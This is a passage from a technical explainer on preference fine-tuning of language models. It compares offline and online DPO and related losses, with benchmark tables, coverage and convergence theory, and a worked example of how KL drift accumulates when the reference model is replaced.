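| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench |
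|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4.82 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| DPO | 9.4% | 20.4% | 5.94 | 5.1% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| IPO | 5.9% | 20.6% | 6.01 | 5.5% | 6.8% | 4.73 |
| CPO | 4.3% | 12.8% | 5.64 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 4.60 |
| SimPO | 6.8% | 20.2% | 6.09 | 4.3% | 11.2% | 5.34 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 16.6% | 6.17 | 7.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. IPO, which had kept the probability of the chosen answers almost level in the Pythia test, beat DPO in three of the six columns and did worse in the other three. CPO did worse than DPO in all six, even though its loss includes a term that keeps up the probability of the chosen answer. MixDPO beat DPO in five columns but scored almost 4 points lower on Arena-Hard with Llama.

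## Does training on the model's own fresh answers help?

However a loss weights the pairs in a fixed dataset, training gets no information about the other answers that gain probability. Online DPO obtains that information by having the model write new answers during training. It repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes two or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person, a language model or a reward model picks a chosen and a rejected answer.
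3. The DPO loss on these pairs updates the model.
4. The updated model writes the answers for the next batch. In some versions, it also becomes the new reference model.

Researchers often call the method iterative DPO when it has only a few rounds with large batches.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe a small case in which fresh answers would matter. A model gives each of three answers a probability of one third, and the second answer's features lie halfway between those of the other two. The dataset contains only the first two answers. If people prefer the second to the first, DPO moves the model away from the first answer's features and towards the third's. Once the first answer's score has fallen by 1 and the third's has risen by 1, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The second answer is now less likely than before training, even though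 people preferred it, and the model mostly writes the third, which nobody has labelled.

If the third answer is the best of the three, as Song and colleagues suppose, DPO has extrapolated correctly. If it is the worst, offline training will keep making it more likely, whereas in online DPO it would appear in most of the next pairs and labellers would start rejecting it.

### Fresh answers without labels

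The model's own answers are useful even without labels, because they show how far the model has drifted. Song and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF when both learn from the same old labels. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means that any model that training could produce gives each answer at most C times the probability that the reference model gives it.

Suppose we train without fresh answers, and the reference model writes only two answers and never a third. If we lower the implicit rewards of both answers by 0.01 from their values in the ideal tuned model, the margin between them stays the same, and so does the DPO loss. But with β at 0.1, each answer loses 9.5% of its probability, which goes to the third. The reverse KL is now infinite, because the reference model gives the third answer zero probability.

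Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so global coverage always holds for some C, though C may be extremely large. If the reference model gave the third answer a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, that answer would add about 4.5 nats to the KL. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on the size of C. DPO's shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C × √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's answers.

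For RLHF, C only has to cover models within a limited KL of the reference model. If the explicit reward always lies between −R and R, the tuned model can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference model. It must also do at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL is zero, so its KL can't exceed 2R / β. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. Song and colleagues warn that even models within this limit can make some answers enormously more likely than the reference model does, so the guarantee may still be weak.

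The proof assumes a bounded reward for RLHF but not for DPO. This assumption is reasonable, since developers often clip or normalise explicit rewards, but it accounts for part of the difference between the two methods. The analysis also doesn't cover online DPO, because the reward model learns only from old labels. Song and colleagues leave fresh labels to future work.

Their own method brings the sampled KL penalty to DPO. They call it hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO, but it is unrelated to the HyPO loss of Yuan and colleagues. It minimises

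DPO loss on the old pairs + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and estimates the KL from answers that the current model writes. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per setting.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| Pythia-1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

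The hybrid method reduced KL by 29% to 40% and raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points without any new labels. Some of the benefit of fresh answers must therefore come from limiting drift. Drift was still large, at 49 nats over summaries of at most 53 tokens, or at least 0.9 nats per token. PPO still had a higher win rate than the hybrid method on this task.

On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method left it at 8.09. The length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% under DPO and to 30.7% under the hybrid method.

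### How one round can improve the next

New labels add information that the old pairs lack. Kim and colleagues analyse how much they help in online DPO with a fixed reference model. Their target is the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Let r be an upper limit on the distance between the current model's parameters and the target's. If the current model writes n pairs and DPO trains on them, then with high probability

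(new r)² ≤ (A / n) × C(r)

where C(r) is the worst coverage coefficient, in the feature-based sense introduced earlier, of any model within distance r of the target. A collects the remaining factors, which hardly change with n. A model closer to the target writes more informative pairs, and these bring the next model closer still.

This example sets C(r) to e²ʳ, an upper limit that always holds in their setting. The starting distance is 3 and A / n is 0.01. The offline column applies the same formula to the same total number of labels, all on answers from the starting model.

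| Batches of labels | Limit on distance, online | Limit on distance, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The main theorem generalises this pattern. Let R be the starting limit. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), the squared distance after K rounds is at most the larger of two terms. The first is roughly proportional to 1/n and no longer contains C(R). The second, R² × η²ᴷ with η below 1, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

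Kim and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that uses only labels on the starting model's answers needs at least on the order of C(R) / ε² labels to reach a distance of ε. Online DPO needs on the order of R² / ε² or C(R) × log(R / ε), whichever is larger. Ignoring constants, if C(R) is 10,000, R is 3 and ε is 0.1, offline methods need a million labels and online DPO needs about 34,000.

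The theorem assumes that:

- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labels come from the true preferences;
- log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation, and some setting of the parameters matches the target exactly;
- the target model's answers vary in every direction of the feature space;
- C(r) grows smoothly with distance, or has an upper limit that does;
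- each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss on its batch.

Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The labels are probably the most serious problem, because a model trained with a biased labeller converges to the labeller's preferences instead.

Even under these assumptions, online training still needs initial coverage. The first batch comes from the starting model and must be large enough to contain some useful answers. If the batches in the example above were a third as large, the limit after one round would be 3.5, worse than at the start.

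Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the pairs from a fixed distribution that spreads answers evenly over the feature space. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on C(R). The fixed half can be prepared before training, so old data can supply these pairs if it is well designed. But designing the distribution requires a calculation over all possible answers to every prompt, and the published experiments do not include this design.

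### Comparisons of online and offline training

The experiments compare ordinary online and offline DPO. In the first experiment, Pythia-1.4B wrote two summaries of each Reddit post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. The online version repeated this for five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs. Across five runs of each, online DPO improved steadily, but offline DPO levelled off or got worse after its first pass.

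Both versions had the same starting model, labeller and training length, but the online version was trained on five times as many labelled pairs, which may explain part of its advantage. Training the offline version on five sets of pairs from the starting model would separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of fresh answers.

In the second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller.

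| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% | 75.9% | 52.5% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% | 76.5% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO, one round | 39.8% | 37.6% | 76.8% | 53.6% |
| Online DPO, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.0% | 77.4% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 45.4% | 43.5% | 77.3% | 55.5% |

Online training, which uses the model's own fresh answers, improved length-controlled win rate more than offline training did. Offline training still achieved about 70% of the online gain and did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

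Better coverage may not be the main reason for the online advantage. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* found a clear online advantage in experiments on over-optimisation, but neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain it by itself. The researchers conclude that the sampling process strongly influences the split described earlier, in which the offline models ranked pairs better but the online models wrote better answers.

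This is hard to explain with a theory based only on coverage, but no fixed dataset can supply answers from the current model. The KL penalty implicit in the DPO loss depends on such answers, so offline training loses the penalty as the model drifts. Online DPO with a fixed reference model keeps it, at least while margins stay small. The hybrid method's results also suggest that limiting drift explains some of the gap.

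*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) classes both sampling from the current model and lowering the probability of rejected answers as "mode-seeking", which means that they favour concentrating probability on some good answers over imitating everything in the data. Song and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that the two have separate benefits and work best together. That would mean sampling can improve on offline DPO, which already lowers the probability of rejected answers.

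Both the source and the quality of the new answers matter. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses best-of-K sampling, in which the chosen answer in a pair is usually the best of K attempts. In a simplified setting, this strengthens the training signal most when the model being tuned is still far from the ideal answer.

The paper's test on language models started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. One round of DPO used chosen answers that a reward model had picked from the starting model's own samples. The resulting model beat one trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round used answers from the improved model, and the model it produced beat the first-round model in 52.1% of comparisons and the original-data model in 58.6%. The first two win rates are close to 50%, and under Bradley-Terry they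 would imply only about 55% for the third. Because the new chosen answers were both better and closer to the model's own writing, the test can't show which of the two helped.

Two results described earlier count against a general rule that a model should train on its own answers. The Olmo 3 developers improved their model with pairs written entirely by other models. When Razin and colleagues trained two chat models on their own refusals, both began to comply with harmful requests, probably because the two answers in most pairs were too similar.

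### When the labeller cannot judge the new answers

Online training also depends more on the labeller. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on part of a dataset's human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. Their method, CW-DPO, gives more weight to pairs on which this weak labeller is confident. When used offline, CW-DPO often produced better models than human labels did.

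They then used the same kind of labeller for online DPO with Qwen2.5-3B. Each score below is the percentage of prompts for which a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the SFT model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Training | HH-RLHF dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Online, ready-made reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Online, weak labeller, CW-DPO | 55.1% | 46.2% |
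| Online, weak labeller, equal weights | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Offline, weak labeller, CW-DPO | 73.3% | 62.7% |

The scores in the table come from the paper's main results for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper's direct comparison gives lower offline scores, 61.3% and 56.6%, but these are identical to its scores for a different model, OPT-13B. Offline training did better than online training on both sets of scores, and online training with the weak labeller made the summaries worse than before.

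Afzali and colleagues blame distribution shift, since the labeller had learned from a fixed set of old answers and was not updated as the tuned model's answers changed. A plot of text embeddings shows the model's answers in a different region from the dataset's. They suggest updating the labeller during training, as D2PO does.

The lack of updates cannot be the whole explanation. The ready-made reward model was also small (0.5 billion parameters), and the paper reports no updates to it either, yet online training with it worked well. The weak labeller may have been too inaccurate from the start. In a separate test, a labeller of this kind agreed with people on only 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, and pairs from a single model tend to be harder to rank. Measuring the weak labeller's accuracy on fresh pairs at the first and last training steps would show how much of the problem came from drift.

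### What happens when the reference model changes

The fourth step of online DPO is where drift can build up unnoticed. If each round reaches its exact solution, training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r / β), up to normalisation. With a fixed reference model, every round aims for the same target. If each round's model becomes the next reference model, the factors accumulate, and after K rounds

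π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(K × r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the solution for a single round with β divided by K, so five rounds at 0.1 have the same target as one round at 0.02.

Take two answers that the original model writes equally often, and suppose that 60% of people prefer the first. With β at 1, the exact solution is to write the first answer 60% of the time. A fixed reference model keeps it there, but a replaced one does not:

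| Rounds with a replaced reference | Probability of the first answer | KL from the previous round | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.002 | 0.61 |

In a training log that measures KL from the latest reference model, drift would appear to slow to almost nothing while total drift from the original model rose thirtyfold. Adding up the ten logged values would also understate the total, because they sum to only about 0.09 nats. The implicit reward doesn't capture total drift either, since it now reflects only the latest round. To measure total drift, developers have to keep the original model and score fresh answers under it.

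Whether this accumulation is harmful depends on what the model should learn. The study of sampling quality proves that, in a simplified setting, repeated replacement makes the tuned model converge on the single best answer, and presents this as a success. Kim and colleagues regard the same behaviour as a collapse, because the model no longer represents how much people disagree. If the reward model is wrong about which answer is best, the collapse also removes the better alternatives.

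Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in REBEL, which trains the log-ratio between two answers to match the difference in their rewards and replaces the reference model each round. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. When they subtracted from each answer's reward a multiple of its log-ratio to the original model, the win rate rose in every round and reached 44.1%.

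The win rate falls by less than a point under REBEL, and accumulation may not be the cause. The constant corresponding to β was one millionth in the first round and 10,000 times larger by the third. According to the formula, almost all of the accumulated push came from the first round, so exact training would have collapsed the model long before its win rate began to fall.

Replacing the reference model, from which the KL penalty measures drift, can also help. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, this change produced about two-thirds of their method's improvement over PPO. The gain may have come only from loosening a penalty that was too strict. A run with the original reference model and a proportionally smaller β would show whether replacing the model does more than allow extra drift.
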